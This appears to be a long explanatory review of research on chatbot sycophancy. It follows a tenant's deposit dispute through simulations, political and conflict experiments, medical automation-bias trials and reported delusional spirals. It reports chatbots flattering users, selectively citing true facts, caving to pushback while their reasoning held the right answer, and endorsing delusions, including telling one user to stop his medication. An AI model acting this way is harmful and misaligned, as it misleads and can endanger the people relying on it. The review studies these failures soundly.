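In the simulations, the user started at 50% and talked for up to 100 rounds. The share of sycophantic rounds ranged from none to all in steps of a tenth, with 10,000 conversations at each step. The simulations measured how often the user ever became 99% sure of the false claim. With an impartial chatbot this almost never happened, because it required twelve more reports for the false side than for the true one, and the chance of ever reaching that margin is at most (0.4/0.6)¹², or about 0.8%. The rate was already clearly higher when one round in ten was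 sycophantic, and it reached 50% when all of them were. When every round was sycophantic, the replies carried no information about the world, so the user became certain of whichever view she had happened to favour early on.

Another simulated chatbot made up reports at random, without regard to what the user had said. It also misled users, but less often at every level. False information can therefore mislead users even when it isn't fitted to them, but fitting it to them misleads them more often.

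The paper's title refers to "ideal Bayesians", but this user is ideal only in how she calculates. She starts from a false assumption about where the replies come from. Someone who blames gullible users could reasonably answer that it is gullible to trust a chatbot to be impartial. Chandra and colleagues therefore tested what happens when the chatbot can't lie, and when the user knows that it may flatter her.

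### Only true facts

In the simulations, a chatbot limited to choosing among true facts misled users less often than one that made things up. But it still misled them more often as the share of sycophantic rounds grew, and the rate was clearly higher than with an impartial chatbot even when only one round in ten was sycophantic.

The model's settings show why. Suppose every round is sycophantic but truthful, and the tenant wrongly says that the deduction is unlawful. Each of the two facts has a 40% chance of supporting her mistake, so the chatbot can back it with at least one true fact 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). With ten facts to choose from, it could do so more than 99% of the time.

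She also sometimes says that the deduction is lawful, and then the chatbot supports the truth 84% of the time. When her confidence in the false claim is below about 71%, she says this often enough that the facts still move her toward the truth on average. Above 71%, she states the false view so often that the true facts push her further toward it on average. At 60%, two unlucky reports would take the tenant past that threshold.

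### A user who expects flattery

In the second remedy, the user knows how the chatbot works but not how often it is sycophantic. She starts out considering every rate from zero to 100% equally likely and learns about the rate from the chatbot's replies.

This helped much more. Users mostly learned how agreeable their chatbot was, and those with a very agreeable one discounted what it told them and stayed near 50%. Moderately agreeable chatbots remained the most dangerous. Users became falsely certain more often than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of rounds were sycophantic. False certainty declined once more than 60% of rounds were sycophantic, because the flattery became easy to spot. With both remedies combined, a chatbot that flattered using only true facts misled informed users more often than one that lied, probably because a selection of true facts leaves fewer signs of bias.

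In principle, the risk to such a user is small. A reasoner who starts at 50% and understands her source reaches 99% confidence in a claim at least 99 times as often when it is true as when it is false. Averaged over all the chatbots she considered possible, she can therefore become 99% sure of a false claim in at most about 1% of conversations. She can still be misled, like the judge who knows the prosecutor's strategy, and Chandra and colleagues point out that even a rate of 0.1% would affect a million people out of a billion users. For an individual tenant, though, accurately understanding the chatbot seems to remove most of the risk under this model.

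The simulated user knows exactly how a sycophantic reply differs from an impartial one and remembers every round. Real users are unlikely to have that understanding. Chandra and colleagues also cite studies in which some people who noticed a chatbot's flattery became sceptical, while others accepted or welcomed it. So both explanations can apply. Selection can mislead a person who reasons without error, and people make themselves easier to mislead by assuming that the replies are impartial.

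### Certainty after a short political chat

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested agreeable and disagreeable chatbots on political questions in three experiments with 3,285 Americans, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 people discussed gun control with GPT-4o. The chatbot had instructions to affirm one group's views and to question another's, and it had no special instructions for a third group. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and added abortion, immigration and healthcare.

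Short conversations with the affirming chatbots made people more certain and their opinions more extreme, while the questioning chatbots had the opposite effect. After talking to an affirming chatbot, people were also more likely to rate themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

Views on gun control can't be scored as right or wrong, so the researchers couldn't compare certainty with accuracy. But the affirming chatbot agreed with each person, and the sample included a fairly even mix of Democrats and Republicans, so nobody could learn from its agreement which view was better supported.

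The third experiment separated facts from validation. Some chatbots gave facts supporting only one side, while others only expressed agreement or disagreement. One-sided facts accounted for the changes in certainty and extremity, and validation accounted for how much people enjoyed the chat. This fits the number game, where the choice of examples mattered and praise apparently didn't. So the tenant may be looking for the wrong warning sign. She might discount "great question, you're clearly well informed", but a list of accurate points that all favour tenants is the greater risk.

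People were bad at noticing the bias. They rated the affirming chatbots as unbiased and the questioning ones as highly biased, and preferred talking to the affirming ones. The remedy that worked best in the simulations depends on users suspecting a chatbot that agrees with them, but these participants were suspicious of the chatbots that questioned them.

These were single conversations. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, includes a three-week study of a representative sample of Americans, but that study was about people's closest relationships, not how sure they were of their beliefs.

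For very long exchanges, the best evidence comes from real chat logs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses about 391,000 messages from 19 people whose conversations had gone badly wrong. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) used these logs to test the feedback loop. A statistical model in which user and chatbot influenced each other fitted the messages much better than one without the chatbot's influence on the user. The chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages, and the users in 15.3% of theirs. These results match the pattern the simulations predict, but a better fit doesn't prove that the chatbot's messages caused the beliefs. The 19 people weren't typical users, and most of their chats were with GPT-4o, an older model.

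### Warmth and agreement

A friendly tone may not persuade by itself, though people often treat it as part of the same problem. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) asked 407 people in the UK whether a fictional city should set aside the money that experts recommended for the risks of a flood barrier. Participants then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which gave everyone the same arguments against the experts. For some, it opened with praise such as "Great question" and added emojis. For some, it also explained the arguments through their job or hobbies.

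The plain, neutral assistant persuaded people most. Warmth alone made the assistant's effect on people's confidence in the experts about 7 points smaller on a 100-point scale, though this difference was no longer clear once the researchers accounted for the length and readability of the answers. An assistant that was warm and also referred to the person's background was about as persuasive as the neutral one. The assistant's style had no detectable effect on people's decisions. In every group, 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the chat.

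The assistant didn't know what participants had decided, so it couldn't agree with them. That makes the experiment a useful test of tone alone. Training a model to sound warm, however, can change what it tells people as well as how. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, found that such training led to more wrong answers, and that the increase was larger when the user had stated a belief. A warm chatbot may therefore mislead the tenant mainly because it is more likely to accept her mistakes.

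### How often current chatbots give way

Newer models seem to flatter people less openly. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) describes a comparison by Kirgis and colleagues in which overt praise in the ChatGPT app was about half as strong with GPT-5 as with GPT-4o. Agreement has proved harder to remove. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than other people did, even when the actions involved deception or illegality.

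Most measurements of sycophancy may also not reflect what ordinary users see. Klem and Peters found that 96% of 113 studies tested models mainly through the API, which software developers use, rather than the consumer app. They compared the two using 1,000 posts from an online forum where readers had judged the writer to be at fault in a personal conflict, and recorded whether the model validated the writer, softened its criticism or accepted the writer's framing. They also described 1,000 other conflicts to each model, once from each side, and checked whether it told both people they weren't at fault. Across these measures combined, ChatGPT's replies were sycophantic 82% of the time in the app and 64% through the API. The figures were 64% and 45% for Claude, and 57% and 47% for Gemini.

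DeepSeek showed the opposite pattern, siding with both people in 82% of conflicts through the developer connection but in only 43% in the app. This two-sided test is the closest to the tenant's problem because it checks whether a chatbot would also have told her landlord that he was right. The other measures are less clear, since gentle criticism can be ordinary politeness and forum readers can be wrong about who was at fault.

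In a longer conversation, models often come to accept a user's false claim even when they start with the right answer. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an AI played a confidently mistaken user who challenged each reply for up to 25 rounds. The table shows how often four commercial models had accepted the user's false factual claim by the end. These figures include a few cases (2% to 8%) in which the model's first answer already missed the mistake.

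| Model | Within 5 rounds | Within 10 | Within 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% |

Few real users would argue for 25 rounds about how traffic lights detect cars, one of the topics tested. But some models gave in on about half of the claims within five rounds, and a tenant upset about her deposit might well object five times. Emotional appeals were the tactic most associated with models weakening their position. The researchers also analysed cases in which a model gave in and its reasoning could be read. In 50% to 89% of these, the reasoning still contained the correct answer.

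A chatbot's reversal is therefore poor evidence that the user was right. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that when a user's objection names a different answer, most fully trained models abandon firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. If the chatbot first tells the tenant that the deduction is probably lawful and then agrees with her after two complaints, she should give more weight to its first answer.

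### Instructions that reduce agreement

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) measured how sycophantic models are and how much a simple instruction can change them. A simulated user sent eight recent models five messages each in everyday situations, such as wanting to blame a colleague for a missed deadline. A second AI judged whether the model had yielded without good reason, overpraised the user or weighed the evidence unfairly. With an ordinary instruction, xAI's Grok 4.6 failed least often, in 26% of the conversations designed to test for sycophancy, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra at 27%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash failed most often, at 64%.

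These rates are probably higher than in daily use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to provoke sycophancy and favoured those that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models, had failed. About two-thirds of the failures were minor. Still, 94% of failures came after the first reply, so testing a chatbot with a single question would miss most of them.

When the researchers told the models to put accuracy first, sycophantic failures fell to 7% for Gemini and 3% for GPT-6-Astra, but all the models became colder. In the conversations that tested emotional support, Gemini ignored or misrepresented what the user had shared 42% of the time, up from 5%. An instruction that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth avoided this problem, but it left more sycophantic failures than the accuracy-first instruction, at 25% for Gemini and 8% for GPT-6-Astra. The researchers had adjusted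 this instruction to do well on their own test, so it may work less well elsewhere.

The judge found no run in which a model with these instructions refused to update when the user supplied good new evidence. The tenant could put a similar request in her first message, but Pulipaka and colleagues tested only standing instructions that the model received before the conversation began.

Changing the training has been less successful. Yao and colleagues measured 13 versions of openly available models at successive stages of training. Versions that had only been pretrained rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, but every post-trained version showed this behavior. Removing sycophantic examples from the post-training data may not be enough to prevent it. Pulipaka and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 in which models became sycophantic even when trained on carefully filtered data,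 and they conclude that nobody has yet established a reliable fix at the post-training stage.

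## What losing doubt too early does to decisions

Since nobody can yet reliably train sycophancy out of chatbots, some people will keep leaving conversations more confident than they should be. Whether that hurts them depends on what they do next. At 60% confidence, the tenant looks up the official rule, asks her landlord for the painter's invoice and words her letter so that she can still back down. Her doubt keeps her gathering evidence, hedging against a mistake and willing to change her mind. At 90%, she may stop reading, send a formal demand and start a court case.

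In the film quiz, people with an AI almost stopped answering "I don't know", but a wrong answer cost them 10 cents at most. Mistakes about health, money or family are far more serious. Researchers who study those decisions have rarely also measured how sure people were, so it matters whether each finding is about what people did or only what they believed.

### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose the tenant will lose £1,000 if she sues and turns out to be wrong, and a housing solicitor could settle the question beforehand for £150. Write p for the probability that she is right. If she sues without checking, her expected loss from a mistake is (1 − p) × £1,000. If she checks, she pays £150 whatever the answer, but she can drop the case if she was wrong. Checking is therefore worthwhile if

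(1 − p) × loss from error > cost of checking

At 90% confidence, her expected loss from skipping the solicitor's check is £100, so the £150 fee looks like a waste of money. If the chatbot's answer contained no evidence, her confidence should still be 60%, and skipping the check to save £150 means accepting an expected loss of £400.

She breaks even at 85%, so the chatbot can do damage without making her certain. Any rise past 85% is enough to make her skip the check, which can be a mistake even if part of the rise is justified. If the chatbot's answer justifies a rise only to 82%, for example, her expected loss is still £180, so she should see the solicitor. Unwarranted confidence is hard to correct because people rely on it when they decide whether to look for the evidence that would lower it.

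Higher stakes call for more certainty. If a mistake would cost her £10,000, she would need to be 98.5% sure before skipping the £150 check. Cheap checks are worth making even when she is fairly sure. If reading the rule on an official website took £10 worth of her time and settled the matter, it would be worth doing to avoid a £1,000 mistake at any confidence below 99%.

Many checks are inconclusive. If the solicitor would spot a mistake only half the time, the benefit at 60% confidence falls to £200, which still covers the fee.

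*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more as its output gets harder to check. This is partly sensible, because a check that takes more effort is worth making less often. It becomes a problem when people also overestimate how likely the AI is to be right.

### Doctors who stop looking

Doctors call it premature closure when they settle on a diagnosis before considering the reasonable alternatives. A doctor who decides that a patient's chest pain is indigestion may not order the ECG that would have revealed a heart attack. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* cites papers warning that convenient, fluent AI output may encourage premature acceptance, especially among less experienced learners. Those papers rest on opinion and surveys, so they can't show how often this happens.

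Randomised trials give better evidence of how wrong advice affects diagnoses. In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that these doctors averaged 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for doctors who received advice without the planted errors. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

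Those averages include the three cases without planted errors, so the harm in the other three was probably about twice as large. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the doctors consulted the AI, though they didn't have to. The trial measured the doctors' diagnoses but not their confidence. Some may have stopped looking after reading a plausible answer, while others may have weighed the alternatives and still found the wrong answer convincing.

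Experience only partly protects doctors from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Each suggestion was only a category on a standard scale, so persuasive writing can't explain the result. The review found no study that directly tested whether fluent language makes the effect worse.

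It is less clear that misled clinicians feel surer. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of earlier experiments, found that wrong advice often made clinicians less accurate. In two of the studies, it also made them less confident in their decisions, with one exception. They seem to have sensed that something was wrong, even if they didn't always find the mistake.

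In contrast, clinicians diagnosing autism showed little sign of noticing when the AI was wrong. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports that they were right 62.5% of the time when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% of the time when it didn't, but their confidence did not vary with the AI's accuracy. They were somewhat more confident with the AI than without it. The paper reports this difference as significant, although it narrowly misses the usual statistical threshold. So we have good evidence that wrong advice worsens diagnoses, but much weaker evidence that it does so by removing doubt.

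### Health choices, shopping and quarrels

The public has less medical knowledge to fall back on than doctors do. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave people written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used one of three chatbots, assigned at random, and the rest used any source they liked. Tested alone, the chatbots were very good at identifying the conditions, but people who used them did no better than the comparison group.

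False certainty is only one possible reason. People often left out details the chatbot needed, and they sometimes didn't use a correct suggestion it gave them. The experiment measured choices about invented patients, and someone with real chest pain might ask more questions.

A chatbot can also remove a reason for doubt by leaving it out. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment in which 70 people read either product reviews or AI summaries of them. Readers of the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for readers of the originals. The researchers had picked summaries that drastically changed the review's tone, such as from negative to positive, so a typical summary would have less effect. Participants also only said whether they would buy the product, without having to pay for it.

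Cheng and colleagues studied personal conflicts in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where readers of an online forum had blamed the person in their position. They then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past with an agreeable or a critical chatbot. Everyone rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising.

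| Cheng and colleagues' experiments | Felt they were in the right, agreeable compared with critical reply | Willing to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, replies warm or neutral in tone | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, replies labelled as human or AI | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The percentages compare average ratings on a seven-point scale. In the live chat, the agreeable chatbot's users rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to make repairs. Neither using a warm tone nor labeling the reply as human-written changed these effects. The agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may be one reason their readers felt surer.

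Most of these results concern beliefs and intentions. The closest measure of behaviour was a message that participants wrote to the other person. 75% of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreeable ones.

There was no neutral reply for comparison, so part of the difference may come from the critical replies making people more apologetic. In the real conflicts, nobody knew who was at fault, and some people who felt more in the right may have been correct. Still, someone who is too sure of being right has less reason to compromise. If the landlord makes a fair offer to split the repainting bill, the tenant might turn it down when she is 90% confident she is right, though she would have accepted it at 60%.

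### Acting on a delusion

In the most serious cases, people have made major decisions because of beliefs that almost anyone else would have doubted. Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant, had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice before asking it in May 2025 about the idea that we live in a simulation. He spent the next week convinced he was trapped in a false universe, according to The New York Times' *They Asked an A.I. Chatbot Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling* (2025). On the chatbot's instructions, he stopped taking sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication, took more ketamine and cut ties with friends and family.

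Torres began to doubt the chatbot when he needed $20 for his subscription and none of its ideas for getting the money worked. But he took his doubts to the same chatbot. It said it had lied to him, then gave him a plan for exposing the deception, and he believed that too.

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, became convinced he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the world's payments. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a syndicated New York Times report, describes his 300-hour conversation with a chatbot over three weeks. Brooks skipped meals, let his work suffer and warned government agencies, including the US National Security Agency, about the danger.

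He still had some doubts. He asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time it reassured him. These checks were easy to make but worth very little, because he was asking the same agreeable chatbot. The lack of replies from the experts he wrote to helped more, because it led him to describe the discovery to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was real at close to zero.

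Switching to a different chatbot might not have been enough. When reporters gave Gemini and Anthropic's Claude parts of the original conversation to continue, both went along with the story much as ChatGPT had. But Gemini had recognised the problem when Brooks presented the whole story in a new conversation.

It is hard to know how much the chatbot contributed to what happened to either man. Torres was taking ketamine and had just gone through a difficult breakup. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of Brooks's chat saw signs of a manic episode, but Brooks's own therapist did not think he was psychotic. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) reports a similar story about a man called James, who spent $900 on a computer to free from OpenAI what he thought was a conscious being. James recognised his own delusion when he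 read about Brooks in the newspaper.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, a March 2026 analysis of chat logs from 19 people, found that chatbots attributed grand importance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, and sometimes dismissed evidence against a cherished belief. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after one that didn't. When users voiced violent thoughts, chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases and discouraged them in a sixth, according to the paper's main figures. An AI did most of the classifying and agreed with human readers on 78% of a sample of messages.

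The logs record what people wrote, but much less about what they did afterwards. Research on ordinary conversations can also fail to separate holding a belief from acting on it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), for example, puts a user who says they quit their job because of a distorted belief in the same category as one who only says they now believe something false.

In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 reports of harm sent to a support group by affected users or people close to them. Of these reports, 33.0% described a relationship breakdown and 16.8% described a lost job. Clinicians judged that delusions were present in 102 of the reports, and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in about half of those 102.

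Nobody verified these reports of harm, and they came from people who already blamed a chatbot, so we can't tell from them how common such harm is or whether the chatbots caused it. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of mania or psychosis, which would be about 560,000 people out of 800 million. Some of them would have had those symptoms without using ChatGPT.

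*DelusionEval* (2026) replayed parts of 18 users' conversations to more recent chatbots and found that the chatbots still behaved in ways characteristic of delusional spirals.

### What too much doubt costs

Too much doubt can also lead to bad decisions. If the chatbot gave the tenant evidence that justifies being 90% sure, paying the solicitor £150 saves her only £100 on average. If she keeps looking for more evidence, she may miss the deadline for a claim or give up on money that is hers. In an emergency ward, waiting for another test can harm a patient whose first diagnosis was right.

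In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered questions about skin disease, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

The doctors could have gained more from the AI. In 171 cases, the doctor was wrong at first and the AI was right, but the doctor rejected the AI's answer in 61 of them. In 48 cases, the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the doctor gave up the right answer in 17. The doctors made each mistake in about 35% of the cases where it was possible, but ignoring good advice lost them more correct answers because the AI was right much more often than it was wrong. As AI gets more accurate, excessive doubt becomes the more harmful mistake,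 even if people are no more doubtful than before.

The doctors' doubts depended heavily on whether they thought the sources supported the AI's answer. When at least one source seemed to, they accepted 77% of the AI's useful corrections but abandoned their own right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where the AI was wrong. When no source seemed to, they accepted 34% of the useful corrections and gave up a right answer in 2 of 25 cases. Chanda and colleagues didn't assign good and bad sources at random, so some doctors may have found a source supportive because the answer had already convinced them. The study also had no group that simply answered twice, so a second look may explain some of the overall improvement.

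In other trials, doctors benefited less from AI than they could have. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with access to a language model and 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the group without access. The doctors may have doubted good answers or prompted the model in ways that produced worse ones.

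In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) had 70 clinicians work with an AI that gave the first opinion in some cases and the second in others. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), both arrangements led to better diagnoses than ordinary reference sources, but the clinicians still didn't clearly outperform the AI alone.

*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* found that doctors examining images of the gullet disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of all cases. Experienced examiners were particularly unwilling to trust the AI, and were more confident than non-experts whether or not the AI was right. Forming a view before seeing any advice may have a similar effect. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people who formed their own view first and then correctly switched to the AI's answer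 were no more confident than people who made mistakes.

Making everyone more suspicious of AI would therefore prevent some errors and cause others. A trial with 72 AI-trained doctors tested a way to direct their doubt at the answers that deserved it. All of them could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, and the recommendations for three cases contained serious planted errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the judgments of three other AI models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the others. The traffic light gave them information as well as a reason to be careful, so the improvement didn't come from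 doubt alone.

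## Checks that tell the two kinds of confidence apart

The tenant's chatbot has no traffic light beside its answers, so she has to work out for herself how much of her 90% confidence is deserved. Five checks can help. They draw on different accounts of deserved confidence, and some are much better supported by evidence than others.

| Check | Account it serves | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Write down an answer and a confidence before asking | Being right as often as expected; a false claim would have fared worse | Experiments on one-off AI recommendations, not long conversations |
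| Explain the answer back and apply it to a new case | Grasping the reasons | Older psychology for explaining; one month-long chatbot study for new cases |
| Ask for the opposite conclusion in a fresh conversation | A false claim would have fared worse | Chatbot experiments on hearing both sides, with mixed results |
| Look up one claim the conclusion depends on | Grasping the reasons; a false claim would have fared worse | Experiments on how people check AI answers, with mixed results |
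| Keep a scored record of past answers | Being right as often as expected | Argument, and chatbot experiments with immediate feedback |

Apart from the record, she could do all of this in an evening, which is cheap compared with losing a court case.

### Writing down an answer first

Before she opens the chatbot, the tenant writes down that the deduction is probably unlawful, that she is 60% sure, and that her reason is the age of the paint. Without the note, she may later believe that she was nearly sure all along. She also needs her starting odds to judge whether the chat was informative enough to justify her new confidence. Going from 60% to 90%, for example, requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6.

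She should keep her guess out of the chat, because a chatbot may treat a stated guess as something to confirm. Asking "Can a landlord charge for repainting after eight years?" gives it less to agree with than saying "I think this deduction is unlawful".

Some designers build this step into the software. In cognitive forcing, a program delays its recommendation or shows it only after the user has committed to an answer. *AI Watchdog* (2026), reviewing earlier work, reports that this reduces uncritical acceptance more reliably than explanations do, at least in one-off decisions. But three versions failed in a study where 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking. The method may therefore be least effective for the people who need it most. *AI Watchdog* reports no known test of cognitive forcing against manipulative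 design in longer AI conversations.

What people do with a pause also matters. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes a quiz in which long pauses before writing to the AI appeared only among people who relied on it too much, nine in all. Some people seem to have sensed a mistake but didn't look for an outside source. One discussed the disagreement with the AI and reported that "it convinced me". *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends adding friction at critical decision points but does not test this recommendation. A pause gives the tenant time to doubt an answer, but she still needs a source other than the chatbot to check it against.

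### Explaining it back and predicting a new case

She closes the chat and explains from memory which rule applies, which facts about her walls matter, and how the rule covers them. If she can't explain the last step, she has taken the conclusion on trust.

In the older experiments that support this, people rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain how a zipper or a helicopter works. Part of that drop was a general loss of confidence, so the tenant should judge the result by whether her explanation has a gap, not by whether she feels less sure.

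New cases are harder to bluff through. If her local tribunal publishes its decisions, she can test herself on deposit disputes by covering the outcome, reading the facts and predicting who won. If each side wins half the time, a blind guesser would get three out of three right one time in eight, but five out of five only one time in 32, so five cases make a much better test than three. The test can also expose an invented rule, because the tribunal won't have followed it.

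*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this check with a chatbot. The study asked 67 people to judge whether news pictures with headlines were real or fake. In each of three sessions over four weeks, participants judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, judged them again, and then judged new items without help. The researchers had removed the items that their system got wrong, so the chatbot normally argued for the truth.

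Discussing an item with the chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average, but people didn't get better at judging items on their own. They were 6.8 points less accurate at the start of the last session than at the start of the first, though this difference could be due to chance. On the new items that followed each chat, they were 15.3 points less accurate in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because they missed more fakes.

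The study had no group that did the same tasks without AI, so tiredness or a harder batch of items may explain some of the decline. But the results show that doing well with a chatbot's help is poor evidence of learning. Eighteen participants were sceptical at first but came to trust the chatbot, and one said it had taught them to compare sources. The tenant may feel they have learned just as much after ten minutes, which is a good reason to try the published cases without the chatbot.

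MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?* presents as a key pattern that a chatbot might teach more by asking questions than by giving answers, but the evidence for this is weak. People were later somewhat better at spotting fakes alone when the chatbot had asked guiding questions (correlation 0.29). However, Rani and colleagues gave everyone the same chatbot and sorted its conversational moves into 21 kinds afterwards, rather than randomly assigning people to a chatbot that asks or one that tells. With so many comparisons, a correlation that size can easily appear by chance. The tenant loses little by asking her chatbot to quiz her, but the study didn't test whether that would help.

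### Asking for the landlord's side

Next she opens a new conversation, with memory of earlier chats switched off, and asks the chatbot to argue that the deduction is lawful. It will usually comply, so she learns little from its agreeing. She can check whether the landlord's case rests on rules and facts as solid as her own.

She can also write as if she were the landlord and ask whether the deduction is lawful. This tests whether the chatbot agrees with whoever is asking. Suppose, as before, that she thinks there is an even chance that it endorses everything and an even chance that it endorses 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Its agreement with her justified about 69% confidence. If it now agrees with the "landlord" too, she should go back to 60%, because it was equally likely to agree with both sides whichever of them is right. Treating the two replies as independent, the probabilities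 are:

if the deduction is unlawful: 0.5 × 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.635

if the deduction is lawful: 0.5 × 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.635

If the AI tells the "landlord" that he can't charge, she can rule out that it endorses everything. She can then be about 82% sure that he can't charge, even if she doesn't count the second reply as further evidence about the law.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites psychological research from 1984 in which considering the opposite reduced people's tendency to favour evidence for what they already believed. With AI, researchers have mostly tested this technique by showing people arguments for both answers.

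The clearest success is *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), in which 68 people judged claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade masks block less than surgical ones. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds and the participant could question both. In the others, one copy argued for a randomly chosen side, so it was wrong about half the time.

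| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AIs debating | 63.2% | 70.1% | 0.231 |
| One AI adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% | 0.335 |

People with a single adviser had a worse Brier score than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. People were overconfident in both conditions, especially when they were more than 80% sure, but they were less overconfident after a debate. For participants with mainstream views, final accuracy was 15.2 points higher after a debate than after hearing one adviser. For sceptics the difference was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

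Everyone in this experiment recorded an answer and their confidence in it before hearing from the AI. A single AI adviser still talked people out of correct answers in about half of the sessions where it argued against one. Writing down a first answer may still help, but it clearly isn't enough.

The single adviser did badly partly because it was wrong so often. From the detailed results of Rahman and colleagues, we can work out that people were right about 84% of the time when it argued for the truth and 37% of the time when it didn't. If people responded in the same way to an adviser that was right on a share q of the claims, then:

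expected accuracy = 37% + q × 47%

An adviser that was right about 70% of the time would then match the debate, and a more accurate one would beat it. The tenant's chatbot may well be that accurate on common questions about deposits.

Recchia and colleagues tested this more realistic situation in two studies led by the company Modulo Research. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could question a GPT-3.5 model whose direct answers were right on three of the four. Half first read the model's arguments for both answers.

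Reading both sides produced no clear overall benefit. People who read both sides were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. Copying the model's answers would have given 75%. When the model was wrong, people who had read both sides were more accurate than the others, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

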